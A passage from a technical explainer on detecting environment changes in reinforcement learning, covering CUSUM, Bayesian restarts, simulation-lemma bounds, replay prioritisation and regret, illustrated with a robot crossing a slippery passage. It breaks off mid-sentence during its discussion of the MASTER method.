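For continuous states, the agent can replace the log ratio in CUSUM with a learned score. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (2025) derives a limit on the delay of such a detector. Like the robot's calculation, the limit is roughly the threshold divided by the average increment after the change. *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (2022) also assumes that both sets of probabilities are unknown, but it requires a reference sequence recorded before the change.

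### Restarted Bayesian change-point detection

A Bayesian detector weighs the possible times of the latest change against one another. Alami extends a method of this kind to transitions with any finite number of outcomes. For each state and action, it works as follows:

1. At every visit, the agent adds a new forecaster, which uses only the data from that visit onward.
2. Each forecaster predicts the next outcome. The probability it gives to an outcome is (times seen + 1)/(visits + number of possible outcomes).
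3. The agent multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened.
4. If any newer forecaster outweighs the one that has run since the last restart, the agent raises an alarm, discards the old data and starts again.

Suppose the original forecaster has recorded 50 slides in 1,000 dry visits, and a newer one has recorded 3 slides in 20 wet visits. Their probabilities of a slide on the next visit are 51/1,003 = 0.05 and 4/23 = 0.17. If the robot slides, the newer forecaster's weight grows by a factor of 3.4 relative to the original's.

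A new forecaster must start with a penalty, or a few unusual outcomes would cause a restart. Alami recommends a penalty factor of about 1/n after n visits. With this penalty and 1,000 earlier dry visits, the robot would restart about 105 visits after the leak, assuming average luck.

However, the theorem that limits false alarms requires a far stronger penalty. With 1,000 visits before a possible change and 100 after it, three outcomes, and a 1% limit on false alarms, the factor must be below about 10⁻¹⁰, while 1/n is about 10⁻³. The stronger penalty raises the delay to roughly 330 visits. The recommended setting may work well in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee its false-alarm rate.

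Alami also proves an upper bound on the delay. As the false-alarm probability δ shrinks, the bound grows in proportion to ln(1/δ) divided by the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities. Alami cites Pinsker's inequality to convert this into ln(1/δ)/KL(new||old), the same form as Lorden's bound. But Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound on the KL divergence for a given change, and this step needs an upper bound. The conversion works if no outcome was very rare before the change. Otherwise, KL(new||old) can be large while the squared changes stay small, so the proven bound may be much larger than the KL formula suggests.

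The method needs only a list of possible next states and a penalty, not the old or new probabilities. It runs one detector per state-action pair, and an alarm in any of them makes the agent discard its estimates for all pairs. Discarding everything suits a power failure that affects the whole building better than a leak in one passage. Alami acknowledges that the detector does not separate local from global changes, and that it favours large ones.

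### A second threshold for suspicion

All of these rules rely on whatever evidence the current policy produces. Banerjee and colleagues add a lower threshold, at which the agent starts to look for evidence. While the score is below it, the agent follows the best policy for the old environment. Between the two thresholds, in each state it takes the action with the largest KL(new||old). Above the upper threshold, it switches to the best policy for the new environment. If the score falls back below the lower threshold, the agent returns to the old policy.

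For example, the robot that spends one step in 50 in the passage might use thresholds of 3 and 9.21. After the leak, W reaches 3 after about 25 visits, which take 1,250 steps. The robot then drives back and forth in the passage and collects the remaining evidence in about 52 steps. If the passage is nearby, this takes about 1,300 steps in total instead of 3,850. However, the robot also makes some unnecessary trips, because W passes 3 every few hundred visits even when the floor is dry.

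Banerjee and colleagues tested the strategy on a simulated shop that decides how much stock to order. Demand averages two units per period at first, then switches to a uniform distribution. Small orders are cheap but uninformative, since an empty shelf shows only that demand was at least as large as the stock. With room for 20 units, the old policy collected about 2.6 to 3.2 nats of information per period, compared with 8.45 for the most informative policy. With room for 10, the gap was much smaller. The table shows the average cost for some of the settings.

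| Storage limit | Cost of a lost sale | Change point known | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 |
| 20 | 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 |
| 10 | 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 |

In all six settings the researchers tried, the second threshold removed 29% to 43% of the extra cost of not knowing the change point. The savings were larger when there was room for 20 units, where the old policy fell furthest short of the most informative one. They chose the thresholds that gave the lowest cost in each setting, so an agent without a simulator for tuning the thresholds may save less.

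The strategy needs more advance knowledge than any of the detectors alone. The agent must have both sets of transition probabilities and the best policy for each. The version in the table also uses the probability of a change at each step, which was 1% here. An agent that does not know this probability can use CUSUM or a similar score instead. If the new transition probabilities are unknown, Banerjee and colleagues suggest combining a GLR test with the action that has the largest worst-case KL divergence, but they did not test this version.

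## Whether a detected change harms the policy

An alarm means that the transition probabilities have probably changed, but the agent should change its policy only if some available alternative now earns more reward than the current one. Wibowo and colleagues likewise treat a fall in performance as a possible effect of a shift, not as part of its definition.

Suppose the pipe doesn't leak, but someone lays a soft mat in the robot's passage. The robot no longer slides back, but it gets stuck more often. The table compares the mat with the leak and with the rough floor, where "forward" always succeeds.

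| Change | Advances / stays / slides back | KL(new‖old) in nats | Steps through the passage | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.60 / 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.120 | 26.7 | Detour |
| Mat | 0.65 / 0.35 / 0 | 0.162 | 18.5 | Passage |
| Rough floor | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.223 | 12 | Passage |

The mat produces a larger divergence than the leak, but the passage is still better than the 20-step detour. KL therefore ranks these two changes in the wrong order. The rough floor has the largest divergence, and it makes the robot faster. With equal amounts of data, any threshold low enough to detect the leak reliably will also raise alarms for the other two changes.

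A fall in reward is also an unreliable sign of a bad policy. The mat adds 2.5 steps to each crossing, but no other route would be faster. The leak adds 10.7 steps, and the robot can save 6.7 of them by taking the detour. Conversely, if a new door shortened the detour to 14 steps, the robot's travel times under its old policy would not change, but each trip would be two steps longer than necessary.

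The same distinction matters in ordinary prediction tasks. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies a model that makes predictions from tables of data, counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than chance could easily explain. With 1,280 test cases, that means a drop of more than 4.8 percentage points. In the Adult Income dataset, the inputs shift substantially, but accuracy rises.

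### A bound from divergence to lost reward

A small enough divergence guarantees that the policy loses little. The argument uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the leak, this distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20.

The first step is Pinsker's inequality, which *Properties of a Generalized Divergence Related to Tsallis Relative Entropy* (2018) gives in an equivalent form:

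total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

For the leak, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of √(0.120/2) = 0.245, a little above the true total variation of 0.20. When the KL divergence is above 2 nats, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, because total variation is never more than 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives a bound below 1 even there. *On f-Divergences* (2018) reports that Pinsker's bound is tighter up to 1.594 nats, a range that includes all the robot's changes.

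The second step is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how much the value of a fixed policy can differ between two environments. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and that the total variation is at most ε in every state. If the new probabilities applied for only one step, they would move at most a share ε of the probability to worse states. This would cost at most ε/(1 − γ), times γ because the next state comes one step later. The new probabilities actually apply at every step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies the total by another 1/(1 − γ):

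change in value ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, the bound on the policy's loss is 0.95 × 0.2/0.0025 = 76. No policy can earn more than 1/0.05 = 20 in this environment, so the bound is uninformative. Computing the bound from the leak's KL divergence instead of its total variation raises it to 93.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the result is so large. The classical argument lets the new environment misplace another 20% of the probability at every step, which adds up to more than all of it after five steps. They track the overlap between the two environments instead. After t steps, at least 0.8^t of the probability is still in the same place, and this leads to

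change in value ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) = 20 − 1/0.24 = 15.8.

This bound is below 20 but still allows the policy to lose 79% of the maximum. No tighter bound exists for these inputs, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In their case, an agent earns 1 at every step before the change. The change adds a 20% chance at each step of falling into a state where the agent earns nothing, which reduces the policy's value from 20 to 4.2.

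Total variation measures how much probability moved but not where it went. It is 0.20 for the leak, the mat and the rough floor, so no bound based on it can distinguish them.

Lobel and Parr also show that comparing the old policy with the best new one doubles the bound, because the change may make the old policy do worse and another policy do better. In the example, the bound becomes 31.7, which again exceeds 20.

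The bounds are informative when the change is tiny or the agent looks only a few steps ahead. At γ = 0.95, the classical bound is below the maximum of 20 only if ε is less than about 0.053. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires ε below 0.0026, which Pinsker's inequality ensures if the KL divergence is at most 0.000014 nats. With three outcomes, the 5% threshold for two equal windows falls to that level only at about 430,000 visits per window. At γ = 0.5, no value exceeds 2, and Lobel and Parr's formula limits the loss from a total variation of 0.2 to at most 0.33.

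The bound is also smaller if the change affects only a few of the steps the agent takes. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average total variation over the states and actions the policy visits, instead of the maximum. If the total variation is 0.2 at one step in 100 and zero at the rest, the average is 0.002 and the bound falls to 1.5, even with that version's looser constant. However, this bound applies only to the policy whose visits were averaged, and another policy might spend all its time where the change happened.

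Even an informative bound can show only that a small divergence is harmless, never that a large one is harmful.

### Measuring the loss in simulation

With a simulator, designers can measure how performance falls as a shift grows. Tonguz and Taschin (2025) did this for a traffic light at an intersection in Orem, Utah, in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*. They trained a deep Q-learning agent on traffic from 7 to 8 a.m. and tested it on other hours of the same day. They measured the shift by applying the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest difference between two distributions, to the shares of vehicles in the intersection's eight signal phases. These shares describe the incoming traffic, not the transition probabilities.

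| Hour | KS distance from training | Share of vehicles that got through | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 a.m. | 0 | 0.98 | 74 s |
| 9–10 a.m. | 0.032 | 0.89 | 221 s |
| 2–3 p.m. | 0.067 | 0.70 | 315 s |
| 5–6 p.m. | 0.069 | 0.66 | 635 s |

The two afternoon hours have almost the same KS distance, but travel time is twice as long in one as in the other. The hours also differed in total number of vehicles, which the KS distance does not measure. To separate the two effects, Tonguz and Taschin simulated 91 combinations of traffic volume and phase shares. On average, an increase of 0.02 in KS distance lengthened travel times by 42% and reduced the share of vehicles that got through by 3.7%. Adding 500 vehicles lengthened travel times by 76%, even with the KS distance at zero.

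They suggest that a transport department could stop using the agent at a KS distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. This rule is risky because, in their own data, travel time had already tripled in the 9 a.m. hour, which is below the cut-off. Equal steps in KS distance also do not represent equal changes in traffic. If the differences across all eight phases are added up, the shift at a KS distance of 0.02 was already half as large as at 0.12.

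The study did not test another controller in the same traffic, so some of the delay may have been unavoidable. This kind of calibration would be more useful for deciding whether to update the policy if it included the difference in performance between the old policy and a retrained one.

### Weighting a change by its effect on value

The simulation lemma also has an exact form, which *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) states for discounted rewards. It replaces total variation with the shift in the expected value of the next state. In the passage, where γ = 1, it reads:

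change in value = expected number of steps after the change × average shift in next-state value per step

Before the change, each cell of progress saves the robot 1/0.75 = 1.33 steps. The leak reduces the average advance by 0.30 cells. Each step therefore loses 0.30 × 1.33 = 0.40 in value, for a total loss of 10.7 over 26.7 steps. The mat reduces the average advance by only 0.10 cells, which gives a loss of 2.5 by the same calculation. Both results match the travel times exactly.

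The KL divergence does not depend on these values. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an extreme case in which every state has the same value, so even a randomly chosen transition model predicts the value of the next state perfectly. A milder example in the passage would be a change in the probabilities to (0.75, 0.25, 0). The KL divergence would be 0.079 nats, but the average advance would stay at 0.75 cells and a crossing would still take 16 steps.

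The Wasserstein distance comes closer to measuring harm, because it accounts for how far the probability moves. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the value changes by at most C per unit of distance between states, the expected next-state value shifts by at most C times the Wasserstein distance. The distance is 0.30 cells for the leak and 0.20 for the mat, which ranks them correctly. But it is 0.25 for the rough floor, because the measure counts progress and setbacks alike.

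If the agent can estimate the new probabilities, it can test the decision directly instead of using the distances. After 200 steps on the wet floor, the robot's estimate of its average advance is typically 0.45 cells per step, with a standard error of 0.05. This is about three standard errors below the break-even point of 0.6, so the robot should switch to the detour. After 200 steps on the mat, the estimate is 0.65 with a standard error of 0.03. This favours the passage, but the robot needs about 360 steps before the estimate is two standard errors above 0.6. This approach also requires an up-to-date estimate for the detour. *When Should a Robot Replan?* (2026) schedules policy updates by regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy.

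### Testing whether the optimal values have changed

With many states and actions, comparing routes by hand is impractical. Li and colleagues instead test whether the optimal Q-function, the long-run value of each action under the best policy, has changed. The test works on logged data:

1. For each candidate change point, the test fits one Q-function to the data before it and another to the data after it. It skips candidates near either end, where one side has too little data.
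2. It measures the difference between the two functions, either as an average over the logged states and actions or as the largest difference anywhere. Candidates near the middle of the record get more weight.
3. The largest weighted difference over all candidates is the test statistic.
4. A bootstrap, which perturbs the estimates with random noise 2,000 times, shows how large the statistic would be without a change.

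The procedure finds the most recent change point by extending a window backwards from the latest data until the test detects a change. In simulations with 25 or 100 subjects and 100 time steps, the false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones. In a second simulation, the test raised too many false alarms when the window began at the change point, because the states had not yet settled into their new pattern. When the window began five time steps later, the false-alarm rate was no longer too high.

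Li and colleagues also applied the test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which an app sent activity suggestions to medical interns in randomly chosen weeks. The reward was the interns' step count. The researchers learned policies from the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how well each policy would have done.

| Specialty | Interns | Change found | Post-change data only, compared with all data |
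|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 141 | Yes | About 130 to 170 more steps a day |
| Pediatrics | 211 | Yes, probably two | About 40 to 110 fewer steps a day |
| Family practice | 125 | No | Same policy |

A correct alarm can still lead to a worse policy if the method responds by discarding older data. In pediatrics, conditions after the latest change seem to have resembled those before the previous one, so the data the method discarded was useful.

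The test does not detect changes that leave every value the same, such as the one to (0.75, 0.25, 0). But values can change while the best action stays the same. For example, the mat lowers the value of entering the passage from −16 to −18.5, so the test would detect it with enough data. An unchanged optimal Q-function guarantees that the best policy is still the best, but the agent may not need a new policy when the Q-function changes.

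### S-TRIGGER and reconstruction error

An earlier approach, *S-TRIGGER* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019), uses a model's errors to screen out unimportant changes. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation and then reconstructs it. It then compares the average reconstruction error in two batches of data using Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances. If the averages differ significantly, the agent retrains the network on new observations mixed with generated examples of old ones.

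They chose the reconstruction error because it should rise only when the network needs an update. If someone adds another obstacle of a familiar kind, the distribution of observations shifts, but the network can still reconstruct them, so the detector does not flag a change.

*Continual State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning using Generative Replay* (2018), by the same team, tested the detector on a simulated room where edible items changed colour. The detector found every change and raised no alarm in 99.5% of comparisons without one. In the 2019 study, which used randomly generated mazes, precision and recall were both above 99%. These results are excellent, but the changes were easy to detect. The mazes differed in colour, layout and object size, and each batch in the 2018 test contained ten averages over 20 episodes each, or 200 episodes in total.

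The method detects whether the agent's model of the world needs an update, which does not determine whether the policy needs one. For example, a familiar obstacle could block the passage and make the detour the better route without raising the reconstruction error. Because the network reconstructs observations one at a time, it would also miss the leak unless the water was visible.

### Waiting for rewards to fall

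A reward monitor measures performance directly, but it can react only after the agent has lost some reward. Greenberg and Mannor show how to shorten the wait. They record a fixed agent's rewards over several thousand normal episodes and estimate the mean at each time step and the covariances between steps. Their test then computes a weighted sum of new rewards, with weights

w = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹,

where Σ is the covariance matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. If the rewards are independent, each weight is simply one divided by the variance, so noisy time steps count for less. For normally distributed rewards that all fall by the same amount, no test with the same false-alarm rate is more powerful.

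To set the alarm threshold, each simulated run resamples whole episodes from the normal record, applies the full series of tests, and records the smallest p-value. After many runs, the threshold is set so that the smallest p-value falls below it in 5% of them. Resampling whole episodes preserves the dependence within each episode, and taking the smallest p-value accounts for repeated testing. The false-alarm rate was close to 5% per 30 episodes in Pendulum and Humanoid, and per 50 episodes in HalfCheetah.

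In Pendulum, the researchers raised the penalty for using the motor to as much as 300% of its normal level. A test on the plain average reward missed the change, while the weighted tests detected it in every run, usually within a few episodes. The variance of the rewards differed between time steps by up to five orders of magnitude, so the noisiest steps dominated the plain average.

The weights can also make the score and the total reward move in opposite directions. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with variances of 1 and 100, so the weights are 1 and 0.01. If the first reward falls by 1 and the second rises by 5, the total rises by 4 but the weighted score falls by 0.95. Similarly, when Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum's pole, their tests detected a decline even though the average reward had risen. They see this as a useful early warning, but the agent was not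 yet doing worse. With a longer pole, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the basic weighted test performed poorly. Running several tests in parallel, including one on the plain average, gave reasonable results in every scenario.

Rewards are harder to monitor while agents are still learning. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two simulated agents, one of which tells the other which landmark to approach. After 20,000 episodes, they changed either the landmarks' colours or the landmark that earned the reward. The table shows each method's averages over three runs.

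| Signal monitored | Alarms before the colour change | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the reward change | Delay in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 0.3 | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0 | 18,424 (one run of three) |
| Smoothed return | 300 | 52 | 298 | 104 |
| Variability of the smoothed return | 8 | 262 | 11 | 251 |

The smoothed return raised an alarm about every 67 episodes before anything had changed, so although it looks fastest, its delay of 52 or 104 episodes is about what one would expect from a detector that ignores the change. The third signal is more credible, since its false alarms were around 2,000 episodes apart. The colour change barely moved the average return, so reward-based methods had little to detect.

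Waiting is much less harmful for the robot. It could raise an alarm when its last four crossings average more than 20 steps, the length of the detour. Four crossings on the wet floor would trigger this alarm about 95% of the time, compared with about 15% on the mat and less than 1% on the dry floor. By then the robot would have taken about 27 avoidable steps because of the leak. With the CUSUM designed for the leak, it would take about 19, but that alarm doesn't show whether the detour is better. The robot could also use both methods, re-estimating the travel times after a transition alarm and changing its route only if the detour looks faster.

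## Updating the policy after an alarm

After an alarm, the agent has to decide how much of what it has learned still applies. It can discard everything and start again, keep its policy but drop or reweight old data, or bring back a model and policy from an earlier period with similar conditions. Where mistakes are dangerous, it can also hand control to a simple, safe controller while it relearns.

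### What each response costs

Keeping all the old data can make adaptation very slow. Suppose the robot has recorded 2,000 dry-floor visits to the slippery passage when the pipe starts to leak, and it keeps averaging over its whole record. The average advance is 0.75 cells per step before the leak and 0.45 after it, so the estimate falls to the break-even point of 0.6 only when the record contains as many wet visits as dry ones. That takes 75 crossings, over which the robot loses 500 steps.

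A full restart removes the stale data, but it also removes the robot's knowledge of the detour, which the leak did not affect. In the study of medical interns described earlier, discarding older data made the policy for pediatrics worse. A restart can also discard data from the new environment. The CUSUM designed for the leak needs about 77 wet visits to raise an alarm, and the robot needs the data from those visits to relearn. To keep that data, the robot can estimate the change point as the last time the CUSUM total was zero and discard only the data from before then.

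The robot can save more by dropping only the old data on "forward" in the passage. It then keeps its estimate that the detour takes 20 steps. With 77 wet visits, its estimate of the average advance is typically 0.45 with a standard error of 0.08, which already favours the detour. The risk is that something else also changed and the tests didn't detect it.

Recalling a stored model makes sense when conditions recur, as when the floor is wet after every cleaning. The agent avoids relearning and can detect the change sooner, because it already has the two sets of transition probabilities that CUSUM compares.

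The robot's safe fallback is the detour, because it takes 20 steps whatever happens in the passage. If the robot switched to the detour after every alarm, a false alarm would add four steps to each trip until the robot checked the passage again. A fallback controller also has to work in the new conditions. For example, a slow, cautious gait tuned on dry floors might fail on oil. The fallback may produce no data about the part of the environment that changed, so the agent needs a plan for revisiting that part.

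Another option is BADA's adaptation term, which pushes the policy away from its old behaviour but does not use the agent's information about the new environment.

### Storing a model for each environment

da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, introduced RLCD, the method described earlier that starts a new set of estimates when all its stored ones predict badly. The designer does not have to say in advance how many environments there are.

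Deciding what counts as a bad prediction is difficult. When Padakandla and colleagues ran RLCD in an environment that changed once, it created more than four models. An extension that uses CUSUM also created too many. Each unnecessary model leaves less data for the others, which may be one reason RLCD earned less reward than ordinary Q-learning in their test. Padakandla and colleagues developed a competing method, and they stress that RLCD's results depend heavily on its threshold.

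Their own method, Context Q-learning, stores only one table of action values per environment and no transition model. Its change-point test does not identify the new environment, so the designer has to supply the order in advance, such as dry, wet, dry, wet. At each alarm, the agent switches to the action-value table for the next environment in the sequence. The table below gives the total reward, with standard deviations, in small random environments.

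| Method | One change | Three changes between two environments |
|---|---|---|
| Context Q-learning | 366 ± 64 | 946 ± 147 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 287 ± 69 | 867 ± 89 |
| UCRL2, restarted on a schedule | 177 ± 11 | 440 ± 27 |
| RLCD | 91 ± 21 | not reported |

The environment changes only once in the first test, so the agent has never seen the second environment and has nothing to recall. Its 27% gain over Q-learning comes from starting with an empty table instead of one fitted to the first environment. The second test involves recall, but the gain is only 9%, less than either method's standard deviation.

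The fixed order also means that one missed change can cause repeated mistakes. If the passage alternates between dry and wet and the detector misses a change, the robot uses the wrong table for each condition. It takes the passage when the floor is wet and the detour when it is dry, until another detection error happens to swap the tables back.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a known order and extended the approach to continuous states. Bazzan and da Silva had both worked on RLCD. Their newer method, Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD), stores three things for each environment: an ensemble of neural networks that predicts the next state and reward, a policy, and the real data collected there. It works as follows:

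1. At every step, the agent computes how much better or worse each stored model predicts the outcome than the current model does. It adds the log ratio to a separate CUSUM total for each stored model.
2. One further total measures the evidence for an environment the agent has never met.
3. When any total exceeds a threshold, the agent switches to the environment with the highest total and resets them all.
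4. If it has met this environment before, it resumes the stored model and policy. Otherwise, it creates a new model and an empty data buffer, and copies its current policy as a starting point.
5. In both cases, it deletes the simulated experience that it generated with the previous model for extra training.

To calculate the total for unknown environments, which the agent has no model of, Alegre and colleagues assume that a new model's prediction would miss the observation by δ standard deviations. If the current model's error is z standard deviations, the reading adds ½(z² − δ²) to the total, so the total rises when errors are typically larger than δ. Suppose the robot models its progress per step as a normal distribution, and its typical error (the root mean square) is 1 standard deviation on the dry floor and 1.49 on the wet one. With δ = 1.2, the robot would detect the leak, but with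 δ = 2 it would almost certainly miss it.

Alegre and colleagues set the threshold at 100, which corresponds to a nominal false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³ per step. This caused little delay for their simulated robots, whose totals crossed the threshold within a few steps of a change. The robot in the passage gets only 0.12 nats per visit, so even with accurate models of both floors, it would need about 833 visits to reach the threshold and would lose around 208 steps.

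The guarantee behind the nominal false-alarm rate assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. MBCD has to learn them, so it waits to run its tests in a new environment until the networks largely agree. For the unknown-environment total, the guarantee fails even if the current model is perfect, because it requires the likelihood ratio to average 1 when nothing has changed, and here the average is infinite. This is less of a danger than an inaccurate model, since false alarms should still be extremely rare at a threshold of 100 if the errors really are normally distributed.

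Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on HalfCheetah with headwinds, joint faults and new target speeds. They compared it with MBPO, which is essentially the same method with a single model and policy. The two did about equally well when each of the first three environments first appeared, but MBCD did much better when similar conditions came back. It used one model for both the headwind and normal conditions, because the wind changed the transitions too little to need a different policy. In another test, the environment changed every 25 steps after an initial training period. MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an ideal agent that started with the best policies and detected every change immediately. The results support storing models for conditions that recur, but show little benefit in a new environment.

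### Scoring old transitions by their change in value

Many agents keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. Prioritized experience replay, a common refinement, samples transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often because the agent can learn more from them. After the environment changes, this can hinder adaptation because outdated transitions conflict with the agent's new value estimates and produce large errors, so the agent trains on them most.

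*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* introduces a method called DEER that scores old and new transitions differently. DEER finds change points by comparing the last 500 steps with the 500 before them. It takes ten reward sequences of 50 values from each window and trains a small neural network to classify the sequences by window. It converts the network's outputs into a Jensen-Shannon score, which has a maximum of 0.69, and raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5.

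The published formulas use the same 20 sequences for training and scoring. The network can easily memorise so few sequences, and the score could then approach its maximum even in a stable environment. Stopping after at most 50 training iterations may prevent this, but the study reports neither false-alarm rates nor detection delays. Rewards also change as the policy improves, even when the environment does not.

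After an alarm, DEER estimates how much the change altered the long-run value of each stored state and action:

ΔQ = Q_new(s,a) − Q_old(s,a)

A transition from before the change gets the priority 2/(1 + e^|ΔQ|), which is 1 if the value stayed the same and approaches 0 as the difference grows. The next table applies the formula after the leak, assuming the robot has learned the new values exactly and still follows its old policy.

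| Old transition | Old value | New value | Priority | Still accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step of the detour | −20 | −20 | 1 | Yes |
| "Forward" in the last cell of the passage | −1.3 | −2.2 | 0.58 | No |
| "Forward" in the first cell of the passage | −16 | −26.7 | 0.00005 | No |
| Last step before the passage | −17 | −27.7 | 0.00005 | Yes |

The score measures how much everything after a transition has changed, not whether the transition itself is out of date. The step up to the passage works as before, but DEER almost stops using it. "Forward" in the last cell is as outdated as in the first, yet it keeps more than half its priority. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the penalty for each step were 0.01 instead of 1, the priority of "forward" in the first cell would be 0.95. Right after a change, the agent has barely begun to learn the new values, so ΔQ is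 probably small for every transition.

For transitions collected after the change, DEER combines two considerations:

priority = (1 − S) × f(temporal-difference error) + S × f(ΔQ)

Here S is the current Jensen-Shannon score, and f converts the size of each quantity to a number between 0 and 1. The agent concentrates on transitions whose values changed most while S is high, then returns to ordinary prioritized replay as S falls. It samples each transition with probability proportional to its priority raised to the power of 0.6, and corrects the size of each update to offset the uneven sampling.

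The study combined DEER with a standard learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, and changed the friction and joint damping halfway through training. The size of the change is given relative to the largest change at which soft actor-critic still converged with uniform sampling. The table shows HalfCheetah's average reward per episode in the first 100,000 steps after the change, over five runs.

| Replay method | No change | Half-size change | Double-size change |
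|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | 11,895 | 11,790 | 9,856 |
| CER | 11,975 | 9,429 | 8,044 |
| RB-PER | 11,754 | 10,506 | 7,332 |
| LA3P | 11,895 | 11,024 | 6,615 |
| Prioritized replay (PER) | 11,835 | 10,267 | 5,204 |

DEER beat the best competitor by 7% after the smaller change and by 23% after the larger one. The study reports an overall improvement of 11.5% across four simulated tasks. When the environment didn't change, all five methods did about equally well, so any false alarms did little harm. All the competitors were replay methods that don't look for change points, so the comparison doesn't show whether scoring old transitions works better than emptying the buffer after an alarm.

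### What an alarm is worth in theory

Theorists compare these strategies by their dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy for each period's environment. Over T episodes it is

Σ [V*_t − V_t],

where V*_t is the expected return of the best policy in episode t and V_t is that of the agent's policy. If the robot takes the passage three more times after the leak and then switches to the detour, its dynamic regret is 3 × 6.7 = 20 steps. The unavoidable extra time on a wet floor does not count.

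A rough calculation shows how much regret an alarm can prevent. Suppose that learning a new environment over m episodes incurs regret of about √m, the usual rate apart from constants. If an agent relearns from scratch at each of N known, evenly spaced change points in T episodes, its regret is about √(T/N) per period, or √(NT) in total. With 10 changes in 50,000 episodes, the total is about 710.

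An agent without an alarm could restart learning every W episodes. It then relearns T/W times and loses √W each time, for a total of T/√W. After each change, it may also follow an outdated policy for up to W episodes, which adds NW. The two losses are equal when W = (T/N)^(2/3), or about 290 episodes here. Each is then about 2,900, so the total is about eight times the loss of the agent with known change points.

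With scheduled restarts, total regret therefore grows as N^(1/3)T^(2/3). Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, note that earlier methods based on scheduled restarts, sliding windows or gradual discounting achieve at best this rate, even when the designer knows the number of changes.

Counting changes is not very useful when the environment drifts. In *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Ortner, Gajane and Auer instead use the total variation V, which is the sum over all steps of the largest change in the mean rewards and the largest change in the transition probabilities. If the passage gets wet gradually over 4,000 steps, the environment changes 4,000 times, but V is 0.4, the same as for a sudden leak.

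One algorithm restarts after phases of i²/V² steps, rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3, ..., where V is the total variation in the environment. For V = 0.4, the first phases last 7, 25 and 57 steps, and after 100,000 steps a phase lasts about 8,000. The regret after T steps grows as V^(1/3)T^(2/3), and no algorithm can achieve a better rate in V and T without further assumptions. But the designer needs an upper bound on V before the agent starts, and the proof also requires knowing the variation within each phase.

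A sliding window discards old data continuously. Suppose the robot estimates its average advance from its last 200 steps. After the leak, the estimate reaches the break-even point when half the window comes from the wet floor, so the robot switches to the detour after about 100 steps. By then it has lost around 25 steps, close to the 19 it would lose with the CUSUM designed for the leak, and it needs no alarm threshold.

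The window length is still difficult to choose. A window of 20 steps would react sooner, but on the dry floor its estimate would wrongly favour the detour roughly a tenth of the time. After the switch, ten trips by the detour push all the passage data out of the 200-step window, so the robot has to try the passage again. It loses 6.7 steps on average with each attempt while the floor is wet, but trying again also lets it find out when someone has fixed the pipe.

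Methods that track drift can do better if the drift has a simple structure. In *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Dam criticises a well-known sliding-window method for allowing the same margin of error for every state and action. If rain slows every road at once, an agent can track one factor instead of thousands of probabilities. Dam proves a regret bound whose main terms grow as √T when a few such factors explain most of the drift. The bound also contains the total variation multiplied by the length of the longest learning phase, so it is good only if that product is small.

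### MASTER and its missing alarms

Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, is supposed to achieve the √(NT) rate without knowing N or V. It does not monitor transitions. Instead, it relies on a base learner that comes with a regret guarantee and produces an optimistic estimate of the reward the best policy can earn. MASTER restarts this learner if either of two tests fails:

1. A recently started learner earns much more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far. Something has become better than the agent thought possible.
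2. The average reward falls much further below the optimistic estimates than the guarantee allows. The agent is doing worse than it should in a stable environment.

The first test needs new learners because an old one seldom tries actions it has rejected. If a new door shortened the detour to 14 steps, a robot that had settled on the passage could keep using it for a long time without detecting the change. MASTER therefore starts additional learners at random times, with scheduled runs of various lengths. The learner with the shortest run chooses the actions while the others pause. A new learner would try both routes and find the shorter one.

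The tests are so cautious that they cannot fail in runs of realistic length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap in the second test is never more than 1. The test fails only if the average gap after t rounds exceeds

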